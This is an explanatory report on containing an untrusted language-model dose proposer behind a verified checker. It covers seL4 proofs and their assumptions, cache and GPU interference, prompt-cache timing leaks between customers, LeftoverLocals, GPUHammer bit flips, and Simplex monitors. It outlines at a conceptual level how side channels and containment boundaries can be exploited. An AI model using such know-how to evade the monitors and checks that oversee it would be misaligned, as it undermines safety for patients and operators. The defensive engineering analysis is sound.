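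Heiser gives 200,000 lines and 11 person-years for the first proof, excluding work on reusable frameworks. On either count, each line of C needed roughly 17 to 24 lines of proof. The security proofs took much less effort because they could build on the proof of functional correctness. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, partly because the kernel has changed and researchers have extended them to other processors.

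A proof for one type of processor does not necessarily apply to another. The 2013 theorem was for 32-bit Arm processors, but many current devices use 64-bit ones. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, announced in August 2026 that it had proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, having proved functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. A maker can now cite all three proofs for 64-bit Arm.

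The seL4 Foundation, which promotes seL4, reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. It also reports defects in mature configurations that the proofs do not cover, and small defects in every kind of unverified code that verified configurations depend on. The foundation cites an independent test of CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found none of the middle-stage errors that they found in every other compiler they tested.

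### What the proofs assume

Murray and colleagues regard faulty reasoning as "a non-issue in practice", because a computer checks the proofs. They think a proof is more likely to mislead because its assumptions are unrealistic or because people have misunderstood what the theorem means. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions in detail.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as described. They also assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, which handle tasks such as entering and leaving the kernel, and about 1,200 lines that start the system. Finally, they assume that caches and the processor's table of recent address translations are managed correctly. Engineers have reviewed this code by hand, but a bug in it could break the separation without contradicting any theorem.

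The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one such bug, a critical flaw in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm that allowed a program with certain permissions to crash the whole system. It affected verified configurations in every earlier version, because the proofs assumed that cache maintenance was correct. Two common frameworks for building on seL4 never give components those permissions. Another flaw, of medium severity, allowed privileged software in one virtual machine to overwrite a processor register belonging to another. It also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the kernel saves and restores such registers correctly.

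The next version followed an audit of code outside the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Anthropic reported a number of the issues that this version fixed. A maker who relies on the proofs therefore still has to install updates and follow reports of flaws.

Compilers can also introduce errors when they translate C into the machine code that processors run. Version 16, for example, includes a workaround for one release of the widely used GCC compiler that mistranslated a seL4 function on RISC-V, an open processor design. For some processors, a separate proof shows that the machine code matches the C. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a page from the research group that created seL4, lists this proof for 64-bit RISC-V and for Armv7, a 32-bit design. On 64-bit Arm, the maker would probably still have to trust the compiler.

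The assumption about direct memory access could cause the most trouble for a language model, because accelerators, the chips that speed up neural networks, commonly use such access. Devices with direct memory access read and write memory without going through the processor, so they bypass the memory protection that the kernel controls. The 1981 kernel in Malvern banned such devices. The seL4 proofs assume that they are absent or behave properly, which in practice means that someone must verify their drivers.

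Many modern chips have a unit that restricts which addresses each device can reach. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes this unit into account. The maker of a one-chip pump with an accelerator would need separate evidence that the accelerator cannot write to the checker's memory. Running the model on the main processor avoids this problem but makes the model slower.

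The proofs also cover only one processor core, but a model on the main processor would ideally use several. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Until that work is finished, the maker can either use one core or use several without the proofs applying.

Timing is another gap because the confidentiality theorem excludes timing channels, such as one partition slowing another's memory accesses. Hardware designers and kernel researchers are working on mechanisms to close these channels. For a safety function, it matters even more that the checker gets enough processor time. The standard seL4 scheduler can guarantee this with fixed turns. Developers originally had to build one schedule into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime, but version 15, released in 2026, added a verified interface for switching between prepared schedules, for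 instance after startup.

Fixed turns waste time when a partition has nothing to do. The mixed-criticality version of seL4 instead gives each task a time budget. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it never takes more than a fifth of the processor's time, and a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100 can still meet its deadline. Heiser expected the verification of this version to finish in 2027, but Proofcraft proved its functional correctness on RISC-V in June 2026. That proof does not cover the security properties. The equivalent proof of functional correctness for 64-bit Arm is under way.

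A time budget is useful only if the maker knows how long the kernel itself can take. Researchers published an analysis of the kernel's worst-case execution time in 2011. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) explains that the 2011 analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody maintained the analysis tool any longer and reliable instruction timings were unavailable. Researchers have been rebuilding it for 64-bit RISC-V. A maker who needs guaranteed deadlines on 64-bit Arm would have to support them with measurements or a different analysis.

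Finally, the developers must configure the system correctly. If they give the proposer permission to write to the checker's memory, seL4 will allow it. Confidentiality applies only between the scheduling domains that the developers define, not between any two programs. Developers can list every permission in advance in a description language, and on some processors a proof shows that the system starts with exactly those permissions. The proof doesn't show that the permissions are sensible, but a reviewer can check that if the list is short.

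### Other kernels and cloud hypervisors

Verified kernels are still unusual. Heiser writes that safety-critical systems generally use microkernels with tens of thousands of lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. He cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 bugs before verification, and a system of 10 million lines would have 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these bugs would not affect separation, and a given machine runs only some of the code, but nobody can read 10 million lines closely enough to rule out the bugs that would break separation.

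Heiser reports that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification a thousand times as long would take about a million times the effort. Splitting the specification into modules helps, but researchers are unlikely to verify all of Linux by the methods they used for seL4.

| Software that enforces the separation | Approximate size | Evidence offered |
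|---|---|---|
| seL4 in a verified configuration | 10,000–12,000 lines | Machine-checked proofs about the code, with stated assumptions |
| Typical commercial microkernel | Tens of thousands of lines | Testing, review and sometimes formal evaluation of the design |
| Hypervisor built into a mainstream operating system | Up to tens of millions of lines | Testing, review and experience from wide use |

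Commercial microkernels are much easier to defend than Linux in a safety argument, but small size does not guarantee separation. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, and cites a public list with about ten critical Linux exploits a year. He works at the university that developed seL4, so he has a stake in the comparison. The counts also depend on how many people look for flaws in each product.

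A security certificate gives weaker assurance about code than a proof does. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. Murray and colleagues compared the upper levels with the seL4 proofs. Even the highest level, EAL7, requires formal methods only for the requirements, the functional specification and the high-level design. The evidence that the code matches the design can be informal. A certificate may still cover matters that the seL4 proofs leave out, such as how the developer controls changes to the product.

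Cloud providers rent virtual machines to customers who do not trust one another, so attackers constantly target their hypervisors. One common hypervisor, KVM, is part of the Linux kernel, which puts a large amount of Linux code in the trusted computing base. Providers can patch a newly found flaw quickly because they control the machines and can update them centrally. The maker of a bedside pump may have to update thousands of devices in hospitals and assess every change before releasing it, so the same kernel would be harder to justify in a pump.

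A few developers want to offer cloud hosting with proven isolation. The company Neutrality is building a hosting platform on seL4 that, by its own description, provides a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads. But seL4's proofs do not cover every configuration that cloud customers might want. Version 16 of seL4 fixed a critical flaw in an unverified configuration for x86-64, the processor type most servers use. The flaw could have allowed a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, to take control of the kernel.

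Proofs may become much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. For a pump maker, this matters most for the code around the kernel. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, most components have fewer than 500 lines, and Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of that size. If the kernel keeps the components apart, developers can verify each one separately.

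### What the proof establishes for the infusion pump

In the one-chip pump, the maker could give the proposer one partition and the checker another, with a one-way channel that carries the proposed rate to the checker. The motor's controls would belong to the checker's partition. The language model might need Linux, which could run in a virtual machine inside the proposer's partition. The maker would not have to trust that copy of Linux, because a bug in it could harm only the proposer.

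The maker would not have to trust the model either, because the integrity theorem covers every program that could run in the partition. The theorem applies whether the model is well trained, has misread a note or is following an attacker's instructions. Even if an attacker used the model to take over its whole partition, the checker's limit would remain 5 milligrams an hour, provided that the assumptions hold. This is useful for a learned component because the maker needs neither a detailed design of the model nor an estimate of its error rate to show that it cannot overwrite the limit.

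The guarantee does not cover the content of messages sent through the permitted channel. The kernel delivers the proposed rate without checking it, just as Rushby's kernel would deliver a packet header. The maker therefore needs a second proof, showing that the checker passes no rate above 5 to the motor for every message the proposer can send. Those messages include negative numbers, values too large to store and data that is not a number. A checker of a few dozen lines that accepts only a fixed-length number is a realistic target for such a proof.

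Together, the two proofs would show that no rate above 5 reaches the patient, whatever the proposer does. They would not protect the patient with failing kidneys, for whom a rate below 5 can still be an overdose. The maker could narrow this gap by giving the checker kidney test results and a lower limit for such patients. But the test results would have to come from a source that the proposer can't change, and someone would have to decide on the right limit.

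Richer messages are harder to check. Suppose the proposer also sends a paragraph explaining its choice, and a second language model reads the paragraph before approving the rate. The kernel still guarantees that the paragraph travels only through the declared channel. But nobody has a specification of a harmless paragraph, so the second model can't be proven correct, even though it controls what may cross the boundary. Existing systems usually avoid this problem by restricting a model's output to something that simple code can check.

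In the common-tools pump, the proposer can write to the drug-library file that holds the limit, so the file is a second channel from the proposer to the checker. A list of permissions would expose this channel. If the maker had declared only the channel for the proposed rate, a reviewer could see before the pump was built that the permissions contradicted the design. But if the maker had also declared the file, the theorem would hold even though the proposer could still raise the limit.

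The kernel proofs barely help with the one-window pump. The proposer and the checking instruction are both text in one context window, and one set of weights processes them in one partition, so the kernel has no boundary to enforce between them. Noninterference would require the checking decision to stay the same if someone deleted the clinical notes and everything the model had derived from them, apart from the proposed rate. An ordinary language model can draw on any text in its window, so its design does not guarantee this.

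The common-training pump satisfies noninterference because its two models run on separate processors. Deleting everything the proposer does except sending the rate would not change what the checking model observes. But proving that neither model can influence the other gives no evidence that they will make different mistakes.

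## Measurements of interference and leakage on shared hardware

The seL4 proofs leave out timing and assume that the hardware works as described. Researchers test shared hardware by running programs side by side on real machines and measuring the effects. One partition can slow another down and can sometimes learn what the other is doing or corrupt its data.

### How a neighbour slows a program

Fetching a value from main memory can take over a hundred nanoseconds, long enough for a processor core to carry out hundreds of operations. Caches avoid most of this waiting by keeping copies of recently used data close to the cores. When two cores share a cache, one that works through a lot of data pushes out the other's copies, which then have to be fetched from main memory again. Memory protection doesn't prevent this, because neither core accesses the other's data. The cores also queue for the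 bus and for the memory controller, the circuit that decides the order in which memory serves requests.

Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, measured interference on a development board with four Arm cores and a shared 1 MB cache. A small hypervisor called Bao gave one core to a Linux virtual machine, which ran short programs typical of car software. It gave the other three cores to a second virtual machine that only read or wrote a block of memory. When the second machine wrote to a block as large as the shared cache, the running time of an image-processing program on the Linux machine rose from 4.37 to 9.83 milliseconds.

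The usual remedy is to partition the cache. The address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, so a hypervisor can give each virtual machine only memory that maps to its own part. This technique is called cache colouring, and each part is a colour. On this board, Bao could assign eight colours.

| Cache available to the Linux machine, with the neighbour writing | Image program, relative to running alone | Sorting program, relative to running alone |
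|---|---|---|
| Whole cache, shared with the neighbour | 2.25 times as long | 1.72 times as long |
| Two of eight colours, reserved | 1.94 times as long | 1.59 times as long |
| Four of eight colours, reserved | 1.80 times as long | 1.51 times as long |

Even with half the cache to itself, the image program took 80% longer than it did alone, so colouring removed only a little over a third of the delay. Colouring also slowed the program when it had no neighbour. With two colours, it took 1.45 times as long as with the whole cache, because less of its data fitted. Programs that use little memory slowed down by almost nothing.

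*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of hypervisor, helps explain why colouring recovers so little. Colouring brought cache misses back to the level without a neighbour, but the neighbour still added 38 percentage points to the running time of the same image program. The remaining delay must come from elsewhere, such as the bus, the memory controller or internal parts of the cache that colouring does not divide.

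Some newer chips can partition a cache in hardware. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested this feature on three chips, including Nvidia's Orin. The feature divides the outermost cache of a group of cores into at most four partitions. They found it effective, but how well it isolated workloads depended strongly on what the neighbouring workload was doing and how intensively. The cores complicate isolation by automatically fetching data likely to be needed soon and letting large streams of writes bypass the partitioned cache entirely. Even copying a block of memory triggers both optimisations.

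### Limiting a neighbour's memory traffic

A hypervisor can also limit how often each virtual machine uses main memory. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) added such a limit to the Bao hypervisor. Each virtual machine gets a budget of memory accesses for a fixed period, measured in microseconds. A counter in each core tracks the accesses, and if a core uses up its share of the budget, the hypervisor stops that core until the next period.

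Without limits on the neighbour, interference made the image program up to 2.3 times slower on the test board. Strict enough budgets for the neighbour eliminated this slowdown but made the neighbour itself slower. With the budget held constant, lengthening the period from 1 to 25 microseconds reduced the neighbour's completed writes by a factor of 2.6. Enforcing the budgets added little overhead unless the periods were very short. It took 14.3% of the neighbour's processor time with 1-microsecond periods and less than 1% with 10-microsecond periods.

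This tradeoff makes sense in the one-chip pump, where the dose proposer can take a few seconds longer to read the clinical notes if that keeps the limit checker on time. But a language model has to read its weights from memory again for each token it produces, so a strict budget could make it very slow.

### Shared clocks and address translation

Cores can interfere with each other through a shared clock as well as through memory traffic. *HiDVFS* (2026) describes a test on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots, in which a critical task had its own reserved core and the highest priority. The task needed about 10.1 milliseconds of work every 50 milliseconds, with a deadline of 15.1 milliseconds. On this chip, four cores share one clock. When the researchers ran a low-priority program on the neighbouring cores and set those cores to their lowest speed to save power, the critical core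 slowed down too. The critical task's response time rose 18-fold to 183 milliseconds, and it missed every deadline.

No cache partition or memory budget would have prevented this. The maker has to know that the four cores form one unit for this purpose, and either reserve all four or fix their clock speed.

The hardware that protects memory from devices can also cause delay. The input-output memory management unit, which limits the addresses that accelerators and other devices can reach, must translate each address they use. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, which several devices may share. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) reports that the part of this cache nearest to the devices on the tested board holds only 64 translations.

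In one experiment, a device transferred 16 bytes at a time while other transfers filled the translation cache. This competition raised the average transfer time from 185 to 272 nanoseconds and the worst-case time by a factor of up to 1.79. With the protection unit switched off, the same competition added only about 5% to the average. The added delay was roughly constant per transfer, so it mattered much less for large ones. Throughput fell by about a third for 16-byte transfers, about a tenth for 1-kilobyte transfers, and hardly at all for 4-kilobyte transfers.

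This delay would barely affect a neural-network accelerator, which mostly moves large blocks. It would have more effect on a device that sends the pump's motor a few bytes at a time. The maker can't sensibly turn the unit off, because it stops the accelerator from writing to the checker's memory. The researchers suggest giving critical devices priority in the unit or colouring its cache, but did not test either remedy.

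### Graphics processors

Most large neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many small processing units that work in parallel. Programs can share a GPU by each getting a fixed number of these units. *PairSight* (2026) shows that a program's speed can still depend on what runs on the other units. A neural network runs as a sequence of operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or rescaling the results. The researchers ran pairs of these operations at the same time on separate groups of units. Operations that mostly do arithmetic kept nearly their full speed whatever ran beside them. For operations that mostly move data, the slowdown ranged from negligible to more than twofold, and it could vary that much for a single operation depending on what it was paired with.

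When an arithmetic-heavy operation shares the GPU with a memory-heavy one, the interference mainly degrades the performance of the memory-heavy one. A maker who tests only whether the language model still runs well next to another network could therefore miss harm to the other network.

In small devices, the GPU often shares main memory with the CPU. *Ripple* (2026) reports that on one such chip, the GB10, the CPU's average wait for a value rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds while the GPU streamed data from memory. The wait rose because each access to main memory took longer, not because the CPU had more cache misses or was running more slowly.

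In another test on the same chip, a program on the processor could read about 150 gigabytes a second while the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own 24-megabyte cache. This fell to about 85 once the GPU had to use main memory. The weights of even a small language model far exceed 24 megabytes, so in a pump that runs one, the GPU would have to use main memory whenever the model is working. The usual software controls, such as assigning processor cores or setting priorities in the GPU's queue, cannot change how much memory bandwidth the GPU takes.

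The limits that Oliveira and colleagues added to Bao would not help here either, because their counters are in the processor cores and do not count the GPU's traffic. A limit has to be applied where the traffic of all devices passes. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) describes such hardware for the connections inside a chip, and reports that it restored the performance of time-critical programs on an automotive design while accelerators competed for memory. A pump maker who buys a finished chip can't add this hardware, so the safety arguments available to it depend partly on the chip it chooses.

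### How much delay matters

A slowdown is harmful only if it makes a task miss its deadline. Suppose the limit checker needs 2 milliseconds and must answer within 100. It would still finish in under 5 milliseconds if a neighbour made it 2.3 times slower, and in 36 milliseconds under the 18-fold slowdown from the shared clock. The critical task in the *HiDVFS* test had much less margin, and would miss its deadline if slowed by more than a factor of 1.5. A brake controller's margin may be closer to that of the *HiDVFS* task.

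Realistic programs may also interfere less than programs designed to do so. In *Ripple*, three robot workloads took only 2 to 7% longer to finish when run together than when each ran alone, even at the slow end of the distribution. This suggests that a generous margin may be enough for accidental faults. But if an attacker controls the software in the proposer's partition, the relevant measurements are those from programs designed to interfere.

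The maker can also plan for a missed deadline by adding a watchdog that runs on its own clock and can stop the motor if the checker does not respond in time. The maker then does not need to predict the worst possible slowdown. A car at speed has no equally simple safe state, so its maker has to work harder to bound the delay.

### Leakage through shared prompt caches

A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or another physical effect instead of a declared interface. For example, if a shared cache makes some requests faster than others, anyone who can time their own requests may learn what someone else has recently used.

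Language models also use a cache that creates such a channel. For every token it processes, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. In most current language models, these numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the numbers for that text once and reuse them. The second prompt then gets its first token of output sooner. If the prompts come from different customers, the second customer can in principle detect from the shorter wait that someone else sent the same opening.

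Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how caching affects response time on an Nvidia A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token arrived after 33 milliseconds if the opening was in the cache and after 150 milliseconds if it was not. This difference is large enough to notice over many network connections.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared two sets of 250 response times, one for prompts that began with text another account had just sent and one for new random prompts. They reported caching only if the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was below one in a hundred million. They detected caching in eight services, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers.

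The researchers could not turn this into a practical way of reading other people's prompts because they could not reliably detect a single additional token in the cache. They warn that prompts based on a known template may be easier to recover, since only a few fields are unknown. They informed the services in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations.

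Most services now keep a separate cache for each customer organisation, but this only works if the service can tell customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers. It found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly, but it found sharing at all three providers when requests went through OpenRouter. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own account by default, so the providers treated all its users as one customer.

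At Groq, every response that gave a figure for reused text showed reuse of another user's prompt, compared with 4.8% of responses at OpenAI. This sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts through the gateway. As in a misconfigured seL4 system, the mechanism worked as designed, but the parties had set it up incorrectly.

### Closing the prompt-cache channel

One remedy is to give each user a separate cache. Servers normally find stored text by a label computed from the text. In the scheme that Addagada describes, the server computes the label from both the text and a secret that differs for each user. Two users who send the same text then get different labels, so neither can find the other's entry. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, already has an option of this kind.

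Separate caches duplicate work when many users start with the same long instructions. Addagada proposes adding the secret only from the point where private text begins, and estimates that this would keep about 93% of the speed benefit. He confirmed the timing difference on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation. The method works only for caches that require exact matches. Services that store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions need a separate store for each user.

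Another approach separates users only when something looks suspicious. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) built *CacheSolidarity*, a system that monitors for unusual reuse of the same text by several users and isolates that text. Compared with full separation, it reused up to 70% more cached work and reduced response times by up to 30%. *CachePrune* (2026) instead shares only text that automatic detectors classify as harmless, though the paper acknowledges that such detectors can make mistakes.

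These selective methods may be reasonable for a public chatbot, but full separation is much easier to defend in a safety or privacy argument, because the maker does not have to show that a detector recognises every sensitive sentence or suspicious pattern. Adding random delays or limiting the number of requests is weaker still. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), delays can mask the pattern but make the service less responsive, and rate limits only hinder rapid probing.

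For the infusion pump, the channel matters mainly if the proposer runs on a hospital server that also handles other requests. Clinical notes often follow templates, so they are among the more exposed kinds of text. A leak would reveal patient information but would not by itself let anyone change the dose.

### Data left behind and data altered

Sometimes one program can directly read data that another left in memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits reported this flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips have a small, fast memory that programs use as scratch space, and the affected ones did not clear it before the next program ran. On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion parameters left behind about 181 megabytes while generating one answer, enough to reconstruct it with high accuracy.

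Clearing the memory between programs removes the flaw, and several manufacturers released fixes. The flaw is now mostly of historical interest, but it closely resembles the uncleared register in Rushby's work on separation kernels. A proof about a kernel would not have revealed the flaw, because the memory was inside a device that the kernel's model did not include.

Corruption is more dangerous than leakage for a safety function. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary memory for about a decade when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated it on a GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). They flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000. Flipping a single bit in one weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

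The attack violates spatial independence without breaking the memory protection's rules, since the attacker writes only to its own memory. Nvidia recommended switching on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single wrong bit. On this card, that slowed neural networks by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

In the pump, one wrong bit could turn a stored limit of 5 (0101 in binary) into 13 (1101). A second copy of the limit, stored elsewhere in memory, would expose the error. The proposer's billions of weights are harder to protect this way, but errors there lead only to bad proposals, which the checker has to handle anyway.

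Units that devices share can leak information as well. The address-translation cache that delays small transfers also reveals something about which addresses other devices have used. Costa, Martins and Pinto review several security studies that exploited this leak. One of the studies suggested that the leak could expose information about work on a cloud GPU.

### Outputs that depend on other requests

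Other requests on the same hardware can also change a model's answer without anyone intending it. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch to use a GPU efficiently. The answer to one request can depend on how many others are in the batch, even though the requests are logically separate and the model does not read one user's text when it answers another.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they still occur. The fastest order depends on the size of the batch, so the software chooses a different order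 when the server is busy.

The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a small change can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may be different. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large language model 1,000 times with random token selection switched off and received 80 different answers.

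The company then rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating a set of answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary routines, 55 with the first version of the new ones and 42 after some improvement. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the ordinary routines, though further optimisation could reduce this.

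Caching may have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues noticed that an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers returned slightly different numbers when the response time indicated a cached prompt. The differences were around one part in ten thousand or less. The researchers suspected that the cache stored its contents with fewer digits.

Ordinary batching therefore violates noninterference, even though no user can choose what happens to another's answer. This would be a practical problem for the common-training pump if both models ran on a busy server. The checking model might reject a dangerous rate during testing and accept the same rate in use because more requests happened to arrive then. After an incident, investigators might be unable to reproduce the decision. A checker that compares two numbers does not have this problem, and the maker could avoid it in the checking model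 by using fixed-order routines or hardware that processes one request at a time.

### When a test finds nothing

A single clear positive result shows that a channel exists, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that there is none. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's prompt cache from response times, even though DeepSeek openly stated that it cached prompts and reported in its responses how much text it had reused. If DeepSeek had said nothing, they would have listed it as a service without a cache. In one of Fahey's direct tests of Groq, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones.

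In tests on their own machines, Pennas and colleagues found that the timing difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, shrinks on faster GPUs, and almost disappears when the server is busy. Someone who tests a service at its busiest hour might therefore miss a leak that would be easy to detect at night. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size when they tested a live service, so the conditions that affect the leak in one setting may not affect it in another.

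If 250 attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The same reasoning explains why it takes 30 million hours of testing to support a low failure rate. This bound applies only to the kind of attempts the tester made, and an attacker might measure something else.

Similarly, a slowdown of 2.3 is the worst that Oliveira and colleagues observed, but another neighbour on the same board might cause a larger one. A measured maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and a safety argument needs an upper bound. To get one, engineers have to remove the cause of the interference or analyse it well enough to calculate its maximum effect.

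### Time protection

Operating-system researchers have tried to remove the cause of timing leaks with time protection, a counterpart to memory protection. Sison (2026) explains how it works in seL4 in *Where are we with Time Protection?*. The kernel uses colouring to divide the caches outside the core. The caches and other hidden state inside the core are too small to divide, so the kernel resets them to a fixed content each time it switches partitions. The reset time can depend on what the previous partition did, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next one.

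Researchers built and tested this design on Arm and x86 processors in 2019 and later ported it to RISC-V with additional hardware support. Its resets happen when a core switches between partitions, so they do not stop partitions on different cores from competing for the bus at the same time.

Communication between partitions makes the problem harder. Suppose the proposer writes its rate into memory that the checker can read but not change. When the checker reads the memory, it changes what is in the cache, and the proposer can later detect that its own access has become faster or slower. Information has then flowed from the checker to the proposer, even though the channel looks one-way.

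Sison reports measurements from a 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu that compared several ways to prevent this leakage in seL4 on RISC-V. With an ordinary shared buffer, the sender's access times varied with the amount of data the receiver had read. When the kernel instead copied the data between two separate buffers during the switch, this relationship disappeared. Copying added roughly 19 to 34% overhead for each page of memory. That overhead hardly matters for a single number, such as a proposed rate, but it would matter for a stream of camera images.

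Two lower-overhead alternatives did less well. Reserving cache colours for the shared memory wastes space, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colours. Loading other data into the shared part of the cache to clear it still allowed leakage when the buffer was large, because the cache did not discard old entries in a predictable order. The team has since moved to a RISC-V design whose cache can clear one partition on command, and by September 2026 the team was adding the fixed waiting time for that operation.

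Sethu's measurements detected no leak through the copying method, but a different test might find one, as with the prompt caches. The researchers therefore want to extend the seL4 proofs to cover timing. They need to prove only that the kernel, while working for one partition, touches only memory addresses that belong to that partition or that it resets at the switch. This doesn't require modeling exactly how long every operation takes. If the proof holds, one partition's activity cannot leave traces in the parts of the cache that another uses.

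By September 2026, this proof was far from complete. The team had published a definition of time protection for kernels in 2023. It first planned to record every address the kernel accesses, but this changed the specification in more than 125 places and broke over 685 steps in existing proofs. A newer approach, proving that the kernel's internal references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, disrupts those proofs much less. The team was still proving this property for the abstract model of the kernel and had yet to carry the result down to the C code.

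These first stages also cover only partitions that never communicate. The one-chip pump needs a channel from the proposer to the checker, so its maker would have to wait for a later stage that covers one-way communication. Until then, the maker can rely on the existing proofs to show that the proposer cannot overwrite the limit. For everything that depends on timing, the maker can rely on measurements, generous deadlines and a watchdog.

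## Built systems that put a neural network beside a safety function

Engineers have built several machines in which a neural network and a safety function share one computer. Most follow the Simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller normally runs the machine and a simple one takes over when the machine nears a safety limit.

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a safe controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the motors. The safe controller may do little more than stop the machine. Engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The design also suits neural networks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture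 for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that nothing in a learned component's code traces back to a requirement, and recommends surrounding the component with monitors and a safe alternative.

In each control cycle, a full Simplex system goes through these steps:

1. The monitor reads the machine's position, speed and other sensor values.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
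3. The monitor works out where that command could take the machine before the next check.
4. If the safe controller could still rescue the machine from there, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
5. Otherwise the safe controller takes over until the machine is well within its limits again.

The monitor can approve a command without establishing that it is a good one. Lui Sha, who developed the architecture, explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), using sorting as a contrast. If a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, a small checker can still confirm that its output is in order, and a slow, verified program can redo the work if the output is wrong or late. There may be no such test of correctness for a command to an aircraft, but Sha argues that it is safe to carry out the command if the aircraft will remain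 in a state that the simple controller can handle.

His example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

The safe controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military jets from hitting the ground, the safe controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex for machines that rely on large general-purpose models, and stresses that the fallback need not offer the same functions as the main controller.

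### The recoverable region

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it violates no safety limit. An admissible state is also recoverable if the safe controller, starting there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time, so the state isn't recoverable. The monitor therefore has to act while the car is still in a recoverable state.

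Suppose a hospital delivery cart moves towards a wall at v = 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by b = 2 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), or 1 metre. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to engage, so up to T = 0.2 seconds can pass between the last check that found the cart safe and the start of braking. During that time, a faulty controller might accelerate the cart by up to a = 1 metre per second every second. The monitor should therefore brake unless the distance to the wall is more than

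vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the cart covers before the brakes engage, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. The total is 0.40 + 0.02 + 1.21 = 1.63 metres.

If another program delayed the monitor so that T rose to 0.5 seconds, the cart would need 2.69 metres to stop. If a slippery floor halved the braking force, it would need 2.84 metres. A monitor set to 1.63 metres could let the cart hit the wall in either case, even with no error in its code.

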